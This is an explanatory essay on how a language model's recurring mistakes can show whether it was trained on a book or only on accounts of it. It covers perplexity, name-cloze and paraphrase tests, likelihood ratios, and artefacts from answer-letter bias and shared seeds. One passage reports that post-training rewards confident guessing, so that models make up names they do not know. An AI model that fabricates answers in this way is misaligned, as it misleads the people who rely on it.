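# What a language model's mistakes reveal about how it learned

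## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Nearly everything it can state about the world comes from the text its developer trained it on, and it can learn the same fact in several ways. The developer may have trained it on the original document, on reviews and summaries, or on another model's answers. Sometimes the model can work the fact out from other information. A correct answer seldom shows how the model learned the fact, because each of these ways leads to the same answer, whereas a particular wrong answer often has only a few possible sources. Mistakes are therefore useful evidence about training that only the developer can inspect.

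In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot about *The Salt Clerk*, a little-known novel about an island that loses its ferry, without pasting in any of the text. The model gets the plot right, including the ending. But the novel's first line is "The ferry came late, and my brother was not aboard", and the model ends it with "not on it" instead. It also calls the clerk's landlady Marta, when her name is Oda.

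The plot is weak evidence, since any decent review retells it. The misquoted line is stronger evidence because nine words in a row match the original, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The line was very probably in the training data, though perhaps only as a quotation in a review. If a reviewer once misquoted the line in just this way, that review is the most likely source. If nobody did, the model may have trained on the correct line and replaced a less common word with a more common phrase. Models make small substitutions like this in text they have otherwise memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with five edits or fewer. A reproduced passage is near-verbatim if it matches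 its source except for a small, counted number of edits.

The first way to test the landlady's name is to ask the model again. If it answers Marta, then Ingrid, then Anna, it has learned no particular name and is filling the gap with guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates. If the answer is Marta every time, it may be a characteristic mistake, meaning a wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly and that chance or general plausibility does not explain. Repetition alone does not establish this, because Marta might be the likeliest name for a landlady in such a novel, or it might come from a more famous book. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) reports that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 got a character's name wrong, they favoured names from books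 they had memorised over names from books they had not. A blog post that also calls the landlady Marta would considerably strengthen the case that the mistake came from a particular source. How much it should do so depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the mistake is under one explanation than under another.

### How a model learns from text

Developers first put a model through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the procedure. The model consists of up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The training program picks an excerpt, such as "drink red wine with", and the model assigns a probability to each token that might follow, such as 35% to "chicken" and 20% to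 "beef". The program then compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to narrow the gap. It repeats this millions of times on different excerpts.

The usual measure of the gap, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the excerpt continues with "beef" and the model gave that token a probability of 20%, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 30%, the loss falls to about 1.20. The loss falls whenever the model gets better at predicting the next token, whether it does so by learning grammar, a fact about food, or the exact wording of one recipe.

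How much exact wording a model retains from its training text is disputed. OpenAI, writing as a litigant, says that its model stores no particular excerpt during pretraining, but concedes that the model can memorise a passage repeated often enough. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models from other companies, all with public parameters, on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* novel so thoroughly that the researchers could extract nearly the whole text by supplying its opening words.

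Text from and about popular works appears many times in the training data. Pretraining uses hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words, much of it from the web, where a well-known book exists as pirated copies, quotations, plot summaries, reviews, study notes and forum arguments. Chang and colleagues searched Google for ten-word strings from novels. Strings from the first *Harry Potter* book returned an average of 3,074 results, compared with 92 for *The Hunger Games* and 41 for *A Game of Thrones*. Developers remove many duplicates, and OpenAI also has methods for catching near-copies and frequently quoted passages, but reviews that describe the same plot in different words stay in. OpenAI gives the example that a model could learn from thousands of reviews, blog posts and short excerpts that Tolkien's Frodo Baggins is a hobbit with a magic ring.

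*The Salt Clerk* is not so widely discussed. Its plot may appear in a dozen places and the landlady's name in one. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on a pretrained model's errors about arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. The error rate should be at least about the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A minor character's name is the same kind of fact. So the wrong name is only weak evidence that the developer left the novel out of the training data, because a model trained on a single copy could easily make the same error.

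After pretraining, the developer trains the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline some requests. This stage, called post-training, can encourage guessing and hide what a model has stored, and both effects make mistakes harder to interpret. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up rewarding confident guesses. A model that has no name for the landlady is therefore likely to make one up. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted passages and screens their output with a filter. If a model refused to quote the first line, or paraphrased it loosely, that would be weak evidence about whether it could produce the line under other conditions.

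### Where the knowledge came from, and how the answer is produced

People arguing about what a model "knows" often confuse the question of where the knowledge came from with the question of how the model produces the answer now.

The historical question has four common answers. The model may have been trained on the text of the source (direct exposure), or only on quotations, summaries, reviews or discussions of it (secondary exposure). The knowledge may have come from another model through distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Or the user may have supplied it in the prompt.

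A model can produce an answer by retrieval, reconstruction or reasoning. Retrieval means producing an answer or passage from a stored trace of that particular item. Reconstruction means producing it from general patterns or remembered gist, without a stored trace of its exact form. Even output that matches a text perfectly can be a reconstruction. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, a study of memorised text, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a numbered list of computer codes that go up by one each time. A model that has learned to count can continue such a list without error even if the list was never in its training data. Reasoning means deriving an answer from other facts.

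The table applies both questions to the invented novel.

| Origin of the knowledge | Retrieval | Reconstruction | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novel itself | Recites the first line exactly | Gives the first line with "on it" for "aboard" | Works out the brother's age from dates in two chapters |
| Accounts of the novel | Repeats one blogger's wrong name for the landlady | Retells the plot from the gist of several reviews | Infers the year of the opening from a review that dates the ending |
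| Another model | Repeats a stock sentence from the teacher's answers | Retells the plot from the gist of many teacher answers | Combines two of the teacher's answers to explain why the ferry stopped |
| Text in the prompt | Does not occur: the model copies from the prompt and needs no stored trace | Summarises the pasted book and fills a gap with what usually happens in such stories | Counts the ferry crossings in the pasted chapters |

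A single answer can draw on several cells, so the plot, the first line and the landlady's name each need to be classified separately. The same words can also fit more than one cell. The version of the line that ends "on it" is in the first row, but it would belong in the second, under retrieval, if a review had printed it that way.

This confusion was central to a real lawsuit. In the *Silverman v. OpenAI Complaint* (2023), the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers argued that ChatGPT could summarise their books only because OpenAI had trained it on them. They also noted that the summaries got some details wrong, and attributed this to the way a model mixes material from many sources. But as Rosenthal-Larrea, Barabander and Dai-He point out in *Summarization and ChatGPT* (2024), the model could have learned the plots from reviews, or from websites that summarise books chapter by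 chapter, and about 85% of GPT-3's training data came from online content. The complaint treated the errors as incidental, but they might have been the most informative part of the exhibit if anyone had checked whether the same errors appeared in published reviews.

Putting the source in the prompt does not remove the ambiguity either. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had two models summarise 25 classics, once from memory and once with the full text supplied. When they supplied the text, they left out the title and told the model to ignore anything it already knew, but they could not enforce that instruction. Summaries from the full text were more complete on average, but for *Ulysses* the summaries from memory were mostly better. When a model has both the text and a memory of it, a correct detail in the summary could have come from either.

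### Measuring how familiar a text is

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a lower figure means a better prediction. To compute it, multiply together the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually occurred, take the *N*th root for a text of *N* tokens, and invert the result:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose the model receives "The ferry came late, and my brother" and each of the next three words is one token. The model gives "was" a probability of 0.5, then "not" 0.25, then "aboard" 0.125. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it had memorised the line and given each word a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

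Small differences in per-token probability compound quickly over a longer passage. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, its chance of producing 50 tokens exactly right is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extractable if the model, given the 50 tokens before it, would reproduce it at least once in a thousand tries. This threshold requires an average probability of 87.1% per token, or a perplexity of about 1.15. Ordinary prose that the model was not trained on almost never has a perplexity that low. Counting sequences and legal boilerplate can, so a low perplexity should be compared with that of similar text the model cannot have trained on.

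Calculating perplexity requires the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. A cloze test doesn't, because the model only supplies a missing word or completes a statement, without answer options. Chang and colleagues blanked out the only name in short passages from novels and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 was right 98% of the time on passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, while one of the researchers, working from the passages alone, got none right.

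They used the test for membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A high score does not show how the text got there, since widely quoted novels also scored well. A low score is hard to interpret because an obscure book might score poorly even if the developer had trained on it. GPT-4 averaged 2% on novels in English from outside the United States and Britain, and *The Salt Clerk* would probably do no better.

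### Why outsiders have to infer the route

Outsiders cannot look at the training data of most leading models, though that would be the simplest way to find out what the models trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies were least open about.

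OpenAI's book collections show how hard it is for outsiders to learn what a model was trained on. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 named two collections, "Books1" and "Books2", but did not say what was in them. The *Silverman v. OpenAI Complaint* used published figures to estimate that the first held about 63,000 titles and the second about 294,000. Based on those sizes, it guessed that the first was Project Gutenberg, an archive of books out of copyright, and that the second came from pirate libraries. Three years later, the plaintiffs in a related case had access to internal documents. According to the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the collections had been called "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2" internally, after the pirate site Library Genesis. If so, the complaint's guess was wrong about the first collection and right about the second.

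OpenAI now acknowledges using books from Library Genesis for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It says that it did not use them for the later models in the case, but that it trained those models on web data that also contains some or all of the disputed books, or portions of them. So even a court record may not show how a particular book got into a model's training data.

Rights holders have the most immediate interest in the answer. By late November 2026, both sides in the OpenAI litigation had filed their final briefs on whether such training is fair use (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026). The judge had earlier admitted 56 briefs from outside parties, by Hendrix's count in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Writers who are not in a lawsuit can examine only the model's behaviour, and the model rarely quotes at length. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million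 ChatGPT conversation logs for text from the 212 books at issue and found 14 matches, most of them 32 words or shorter.

Evaluators, who test what models can do, worry that a model that met the exam questions in training can score well without the skill the exam should measure. Chang and colleagues saw a version of this in GPT models, which were better at dating novels they had memorised than novels they had not. If a developer removes documents about dangerous subjects from the training data, safety researchers need to find out whether the model can still piece the content together from the textbooks, news reports and passing mentions that remain.

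## How to collect mistakes and weigh them as evidence

People used errors to trace copies long before language models existed. Textual critics, mapmakers, examiners and experts on disputed authorship each have a version of the method, and each version fails in ways that matter for models too.

### Tracing copies through their peculiarities

Most ancient books survive only as handwritten copies of earlier copies. To work out which manuscript descends from which, textual critics compare the errors that manuscripts share. The University of Helsinki's *Common errors method* explains that shared correct readings don't help, because the common ancestor of all the copies would already have contained them.

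The *Discourses* of the Stoic philosopher Epictetus are an unusually clear example. One page of a manuscript in Oxford's Bodleian Library has an ink smudge, and all the other manuscripts have gaps in several lines at that point. J.L.G. Mowat noticed this in the 1870s and concluded that every other surviving copy descends from the Oxford manuscript, as Sellars recounts in *Epictetus, Dissertationes 1.18.10* (2016). The smudge also shows who copied from whom, because a scribe who couldn't read through it would leave gaps, but gaps in another copy could not have caused the smudge.

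Few errors are this informative. According to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, a useful error is one that several copyists would not easily make independently and that a later copyist could not easily correct. This is hard to judge in advance, and some scholars treat it as a matter of degree and weight errors differently. Many people quoting the invented novel *The Salt Clerk* might write "on it" for "aboard", but very few would independently leave out the same eleven words.

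The method also works poorly when a scribe worked from two manuscripts at once, because the copy inherits errors from both and has no single line of descent. The philologist Paul Maas thought this problem had no remedy. A language model is an extreme case because it learns from a vast number of documents. A shared error can show where one detail came from, but the detail next to it may have come from somewhere else.

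Publishers of maps and directories do not wait for errors to occur. They plant them. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas phone company, put fictitious listings in its directory to catch copyists. A rival directory published by Feist in 1983 had 46,878 listings, of which 1,309 were identical to Rural's, and four of those were fictitious. Feist could have collected the other 1,305 by contacting the subscribers, so the four false listings were much better evidence of copying than all the true ones. (Feist still won in the US Supreme Court in 1991, because copyright did not protect the names and numbers it had copied.)

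An innocent error can look like a planted one. OpenStreetMap's *Copyright Easter Eggs* describes "paper streets", which a developer includes in plans submitted to the government but never builds. Two mapmakers who consult the same plans will both show the nonexistent street, even though neither copied the other. A planted entry can also stop being evidence of copying. In the 1920s the mapmaking company General Drafting invented a hamlet in New York State called Agloe. A nearby fishing lodge later took the name, and after that a rival could put Agloe on a map without copying anyone. Errors in a model's training data spread similarly. For example, the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has spread through scientific papers.

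Examiners look for identical wrong answers. Two students who both choose the right option may know it, but if they choose the same wrong option on question after question, one may have copied. In Chicago, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched school test results for classes with improbable blocks of identical answers, a possible sign that a teacher had filled them in. The school system retested some of these classes in 2002, and their scores fell sharply, while scores held up in classes that had made large gains with ordinary answer patterns. The retest was important because pupils taught the same wrong method will make the same mistakes without cheating.

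Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. If two students guess at random among three wrong options, they match a third of the time. If each picks the same tempting option 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly, they match 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

Forensic stylometry attributes a disputed text to an author by comparing writing habits, such as spellings, favourite words, and how often very common words occur. In 2013 the computer scientist Patrick Juola compared a crime novel by the unknown "Robert Galbraith" with the work of several known writers and found that J.K. Rowling matched best. Rowling then admitted she had written it. But a comparison like this can only rank the candidates the analyst includes. Donald Foster, a literary scholar, attributed a 1612 funeral elegy signed "W.S." to Shakespeare, largely because of its style. Other scholars later made a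 stronger case for the dramatist John Ford, and Foster conceded. Writers can also disguise their own habits or imitate someone else's. Researchers now apply the same techniques to text from language models, where the list of candidates is just as likely to be incomplete.

### How much a mistake should change the odds

In all of these cases, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the peculiarity would have been without copying. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, puts this into numbers:

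odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a model's mistake is the probability of the mistake if the developer trained the model on the source, divided by its probability if the developer did not.

Suppose that *The Salt Clerk* gives a real lighthouse 219 steps, when it has 186. A user asks a model how many steps the lighthouse really has, and the model answers 219. If the model trained on the novel, the probability of that answer might be 0.3, since models don't retain most such details. Otherwise it might be 0.001. The likelihood ratio is then 300. If the odds that the developer had used the novel were 1 to 20 before the answer, they are now 300 to 20, or 15 to 1. The probability has risen from about 5% to about 94%.

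The table compares this with two other results, again with invented numbers and starting from odds of 1 to 20.

| Result | Probability if trained on the novel | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers 219 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 300 | 15 to 1 |
| The model describes the novel's ending correctly | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | About 1 to 13 |
| The model does not answer 219 | 0.7 | 0.999 | 0.7 | About 1 to 29 |

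The correct description of the ending barely changes the odds. It would take about fourteen independent correct answers of this kind to provide as much evidence as the one mistake, and they would seldom be independent, since one good plot summary could supply them all. The absence of the mistake is also weak evidence, because even a model trained on the novel usually wouldn't give the wrong number.

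Now suppose that the same paragraph of the novel also misnames the lighthouse's architect, and that the model repeats this error too. If each mistake has a ratio of 300, it is tempting to multiply them and get 90,000, which would raise the odds to 4,500 to 1. That would be right only if the mistakes were independent under each explanation, and they are not. If a model gave the wrong number of steps without having trained on the novel, the likeliest reason is that a web page quoted the paragraph, and the same quotation would have included the architect. The second mistake therefore needs a ratio that takes the first one as given:

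combined ratio = ratio for the first mistake × ratio for the second, given the first

Suppose a model that has already answered 219 also misnames the architect with probability 0.5 if it trained on the novel and 0.25 if it did not. The second mistake then has a ratio of only 2, which makes the combined ratio 600 and the final odds 30 to 1. An equally unusual mistake from a different chapter would be much stronger evidence, because one quotation would be unlikely to cover both.

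Repeating a question does not produce independent mistakes. If a model wrongly answers 219 in forty of fifty attempts, all forty answers depend on the same training history. The repetition shows that the answer is stable, which is a reason to investigate where it came from, but it would be wrong to multiply the likelihood ratio by itself forty times.

The most important probability is that of the model making the mistake without training on the source, and it is easy to underestimate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a review repeated the figure of 219, and that a model trained on such a review would give that figure with probability 0.3. The probability without the novel then rises from 0.001 to about 0.016, the ratio falls from 300 to about 19, and the final odds are roughly even. An investigator who has not searched for reviews, quotations and study notes has little basis for a ratio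 of 300.

Control models, which cannot have trained on the source, can be used to estimate how often the mistake occurs without it. If none of *N* independent answers contains the mistake, its true rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. With fifty clean answers, that limit is about 6%. If a model trained on the source would make the mistake with probability 0.3, this supports a likelihood ratio of only about 5. Supporting a rate of 0.001 would take about 3,000 clean answers, which should come from several models because results from one model may not apply to others.

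### Collecting the mistakes

The investigator should write down what each explanation predicts before asking any questions, because almost any mistake will fit some explanation afterwards. Suppose a search on *The Salt Clerk* has found one blog post that gives the landlady the wrong name, and no account that mentions the lighthouse steps. The predictions might then look like this.

| Question | Trained on the novel | Trained only on accounts of it | Trained on neither |
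|---|---|---|---|
| What is the landlady's name? | Oda in some answers | Marta in many answers | A different name each time |
| How many steps does the lighthouse really have? | 219 in some answers | 186, or scattered guesses | 186, or scattered guesses |
| What is the clerk's dog called? (The novel has no dog.) | "There is no dog", or a different name each time | A different name each time | A different name each time |

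An investigator who changes the analysis after seeing the answers should say so in the write-up. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) studied whether a model's agreement with itself indicates that it is correct. Ding chose the two main comparisons after earlier analyses of the same data, and therefore presents their significance tests as descriptive rather than as confirmation of a prediction.

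The questions should be about details that nobody could guess, such as minor names, arbitrary numbers and errors in the source. One way to check this is to have someone who has not read the source try to answer them, as Chang and colleagues did with their cloze test. Details from the blurb or the opening pages are poor choices because reviewers repeat them. Spreading the questions over many chapters also helps, so that no single quotation could account for several answers.

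The next step is to ask each question many times, with the model set to sample from its probabilities. A model set to always pick the most likely token gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating the question reveals nothing. Ding analysed data from 53 graduate students who had each asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models questions, collecting 50 answers per question. On several questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems with four options each, every student who asked the question got the same wrong answer all 50 times. Answers to competition mathematics problems can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and the wrong ones were often scattered.

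The students wrote their own prompts, and this affected which mistakes recurred. Ding counted GPT-4.1 as confidently wrong on a question if at least 80% of its answers agreed and no more than 30% were right. It was confidently wrong for at least one student on 50% of the GPQA questions, but for every student on only 28%. The share it would get confidently wrong under any wording is probably lower still, because an average of only two or three students asked each question. An investigator who uses a single wording may be studying the effect of that wording. Investigators also need to record the exact model version and the date, which the students had not done, and to turn off web search, because the model might otherwise look up the answer.

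Some of the questions should have no true answer. An investigator can ask about a chapter that does not exist, or about the landlady in a novel that nobody has written. If the model often calls that landlady Marta too, Marta is its usual name for a landlady, and the blog post is much less likely to be the source of the name.

Sources published after the model's training ended serve a similar purpose. The model cannot have learned from them, so how often the method finds apparent traces of them shows how often it gives a false alarm. They should resemble the source under investigation in genre, style and fame, or the comparison will be unfair. The developer's stated cutoff date may not be enough to show that a source was absent from the training data, because later rounds of training can add newer text, and parts of a book may have appeared online before publication.

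After collecting the model's answers, the investigator compares each one with the matching passage in the candidate source and in its rivals, including reviews and other editions, and with the most common error on the web. The investigator should record mismatches as well as matches. If the model repeats three of the novel's errors but gets forty equally obscure details wrong in ways that match nothing, the three matches are much weaker evidence than they would seem if listed alone.

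The people who classify the answers should not know what the investigator hopes to find. A coder who expects the model to have read the novel will tend to classify "The ferry was late and my brother wasn't on it" as a near-verbatim version of the first line rather than a paraphrase. The investigator should write rules for such cases before coding starts, and should give coders the answers unlabelled, in random order, and mixed with answers from control models. If two people code the same answers separately, their rate of disagreement shows how much the result depends on judgement.

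### Artefacts that pass for characteristic mistakes

A model can repeat a mistake for reasons unrelated to what it has learned about the subject. This is especially likely on multiple-choice tests, because a model may prefer one answer letter to the others. In an extreme case, Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, answered "A" 81% of the time. It did well on questions whose correct answer was A and worse than random guessing on the rest. Someone who saw only its scores might have concluded that it knew one set of facts and lacked another.

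Ali tested whether groups of mistakes come from shared gaps in knowledge. If several questions depend on the same fact, a model that lacks the fact should fail all of them, and a model that knows it should do better on all of them. Ali gave 24 models 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, and recorded each answer as right or wrong. Ali then used the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between questions to look for groups of questions that the same models tended to get right and the same models tended to get wrong. A large eigenvalue indicates a pattern that many questions share.

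The largest pattern was overall ability, as expected. The second had an eigenvalue of 49.9, higher than in 99% of simulations where the models differed in one general skill and guessed when they did not know. It seems to reflect a preference for certain answer letters rather than a shared gap in knowledge, because a model's score on the pattern rose with its share of "A" answers (a correlation of 0.76) and fell with its share of "D" answers (−0.90).

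To separate the letters from the content, Ali asked every question four times, moving the options along by one place each time. A question whose answer had been at B had it at C, then at D, then at A. A gap in knowledge should stay with the question, whereas a preference for a letter should stay with the letter. The pattern followed the letter, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64, and hardly followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16). Most of the pattern came from Llama-3.2-1B. Removing that model lowered the eigenvalue to 35.0, within the range of the simulations, while removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4. A smaller letter effect remained among the other 23 models.

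Rotating the options also allows stricter scoring, in which a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right with the answer in all four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, because its four letter probabilities add up to 1 and their product is largest when each is 1/4. With this scoring, Ali found only a weak remaining pattern, of borderline statistical significance. It disappeared when Ali kept just one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ali did not test why close relatives fail together, so shared training data remains a possible reason.

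The position of the options affects larger models too. In a smaller experiment on 48 GPQA questions, Ding shuffled the options twice and checked whether the content of the model's most frequent answer stayed the same. It did for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1-mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose "D" about 15% of the time, whichever option was there. A repeated wrong letter is therefore poor evidence of a repeated wrong belief. Open-ended questions avoid this problem and also remove other giveaways in the options, such as the shortcuts found in some biology tests.

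The random numbers used in sampling can also create false patterns. A sampling program starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. At each step, the program draws a random number for every possible token, divides the token's probability by that number, and outputs the token with the largest result. If all the questions in one pass through a test share a seed, they get the same draws, so a draw that happens to favour "B" will push the answer towards "B" on every question where the options have similar probabilities.

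Ali checked this within single models, where knowledge is fixed and so cannot explain why questions go right or wrong together from one pass to the next. Twelve runs with a separate seed for every answer showed no detectable pattern. In one run with a shared seed and two with a shared prompt, the patterns were far stronger than in any of 1,000 simulations. With the shared seed, the proportions of A, B, C and D answers varied from pass to pass almost 12 times as much as chance would predict. The total number of correct answers looked normal because gains on questions where one letter was correct cancelled losses on the others, so a check of overall scores would have missed the problem.

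In the two shared-prompt runs, every question in a pass followed the same five worked examples. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the letters of the example answers. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but its answers to doubtful questions agreed more between passes that shared an example. The remedy is to give every answer its own seed and to vary any examples from question to question.

Ali's negative results don't rule out a source that influenced only a few questions. The test was good at detecting a weak influence spread over many questions, but it detected an influence confined to nine questions in at most about a quarter of simulations. A single book would probably affect a small cluster of questions like this, so direct comparison with the candidate source is a better way to look for its influence than a search for patterns across a whole test.

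### Comparing the wrong answers of two models

Two models may give the same wrong answer because they favour the same letter, which complicates the comparison much as tempting options complicate exam marking. If both favour C, they will often agree on C by chance. With four options, we therefore can't assume that chance agreement would occur on a third of the questions they both get wrong, as it would if each model picked evenly among the three wrong answers.

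Ding dealt with this using a permutation test, which keeps each model's wrong answers but shuffles which questions they belong to. Counting the matches after many shuffles shows how often the models would agree just because they favor certain answer letters. Ding then compared this with the real agreement between GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected from letter habits | Probability of a result this high by chance |
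|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The agreement with Haiku and Sonnet was about twice what letter habits would produce. Agreement with Opus was also higher than letter habits would produce, but that result could more easily be due to chance because it rests on only 12 questions. So the models shared some errors for reasons connected with the questions. Overlapping training data may be one reason, but the test cannot distinguish it from a wrong option that would tempt almost anyone. To separate the two, an investigator would need to know how often people or unrelated models choose each wrong option, and give more weight to matches on the rarely chosen ones. A flawed question can also produce agreement. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong,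 and on one of those they all chose D where the answer key has B, so the mistake may be in the key.

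## Did the model read the source or only accounts of it?

A model can learn a plot from reviews alone, so whether it trained on the text itself should show in the wording it can reproduce. *The Salt Clerk* contains hundreds of paragraphs that nobody has quoted, such as a description of the clerk's supper. A model that can complete that description word for word almost certainly trained on the text, while one that can complete only the often-quoted first line may have trained only on reviews.

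The table lists the main predictions and how far researchers have tested them.

| What to examine | Trained on the full text | Trained only on accounts | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact passages | Unremarkable passages from all over the book | Only passages that people often quote | Well, with the help of a model whose developer reportedly left out whole copyrighted books |
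| Rare words and minor names | Often exact | Famous names from the same author or series in place of minor ones | Partly: most studies compare old books with new ones, not full texts with accounts |
| Wording of a scene | Mostly right, with small local slips such as "on it" for "aboard" | The right events in the wrong words | Hardly at all as a way to tell the two routes apart |
| Errors about the plot | The author's own errors | Errors that a reviewer or summariser made first | Hardly at all |

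A model trained on the full text may not behave as predicted, because models retain little of most books. The last two rows concern mistakes most directly, but the main studies count right answers and mostly ignore the content of the wrong ones.

### Filling in a missing name

In their 2023 test, the name cloze, Chang and colleagues had a model fill in the name missing from a passage. They used a program to find passages with only one name, and drew 100 from each of 571 books. In the prompt, they told the model that the passage was in its training data, gave it two solved examples, and required a one-word guess even if it was uncertain. A book's score is the percentage of its blanks that the model fills correctly.

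Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, repeated the test on freely available models, which averaged less than 1%, compared with 6.8% for GPT-4 and 2.5% for ChatGPT in the earlier test. GPT-4 scored about 24% on works from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3% on romance novels. Its scores were also higher for books whose text returned more Google results (a correlation of 0.54), which is consistent with training on either the books themselves or accounts of them.

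A model can also get a name right without remembering the passage. Zhang and colleagues found that the program had left clues in passages from *Harry Potter*, including "Muggles", "Quidditch" and sometimes "Hogwarts", and that Hagrid's dialect alone identifies the book. Once a model recognises the book, it can guess the hero. The hero was the right answer to 29.5% of the English questions, so a model that recognised every book and always named the hero would score over four times GPT-4's average. It could learn enough to do that from reviews. A better version of the test would count only minor characters, or at least compare each book's score with the share of blanks that its hero fills.

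In the passages from J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, the right answer was "Melkor" eight times, and ChatGPT never gave it. It answered "Aragorn" four times, which was never right. Aragorn is a hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, a far more famous book by the same author. ChatGPT apparently identified the setting as Tolkien's world and supplied one of its best-known names. This suggests it was not retrieving the passages, though it could still have trained on the book without retaining them.

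To see when a model learns a book, Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo 7B, whose developer has published its training data and copies of the model saved during training. Scores on *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, both out of copyright, jumped near the end of training, where the developer had placed collections of literature. The score on *The Silmarillion*, which is still in copyright, did not jump. OLMo filled in one of the book's names correctly early in training, and the score then stayed fairly steady. The researchers suggest that excerpts from the book were scattered through the training data. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They tested four books at 14 points, OLMo scored below 0.3% on average across all the books, and they could not match the saved copies to particular parts of the data.

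They also tried a test that does not depend on names, giving ChatGPT ten tokens from a passage and counting how many of the next ten it reproduced. ChatGPT scored 0.5% on the control, an unpublished Chinese novel in machine translation, and at least 3.8% on each of four published novels. It did worse on *The Silmarillion* than its name cloze score for the book would suggest, which fits the idea that it had been guessing names from a familiar fictional world.

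### Choosing the original from paraphrases

Chatbots often refuse to continue a copyrighted passage. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) avoid this by asking the model to recognise a passage instead of producing it. They take about 34 passages from a book, typically around 128 tokens each, and have Anthropic's Claude 2 write three paraphrases of each. They then show the model being tested all four versions, name the book and its author, and ask which is the original.

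Because models favour certain answer letters, the researchers repeat each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. A model that always answers "A" is then right exactly 25% of the time. A book with 30 passages produces 720 answers, and the book's score is the share that are correct. The researchers get a baseline by scoring books from 2023 or later, which the models could not have trained on. A score well above the baseline suggests the book was in the training data.

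If a model's probabilities are available, the researchers can also correct for its letter preferences directly. They ask it about 30 other unseen books and average the probability it gives to each letter. If "A" gets 40% instead of the expected 25%, they subtract 15 percentage points from "A" in every later answer before picking the most probable letter.

In questions about the older books, ChatGPT chose the original passage on 72% of them and Claude 2.1 on 73%. Ten people who tried a sample of the questions got 34% right, so the original was not obvious to human readers.

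For models whose probabilities are available, Duarte and colleagues measured how well the scores separated older books from new ones. On average, a randomly chosen older book scored higher than a randomly chosen new one 92% of the time (an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance). They emphasise the improvement over Min-K% Prob, an earlier method based on a passage's least predictable tokens, which reached 0.84. But a much simpler method, comparing a passage's perplexity with that of its lower-case version, reached 0.90.

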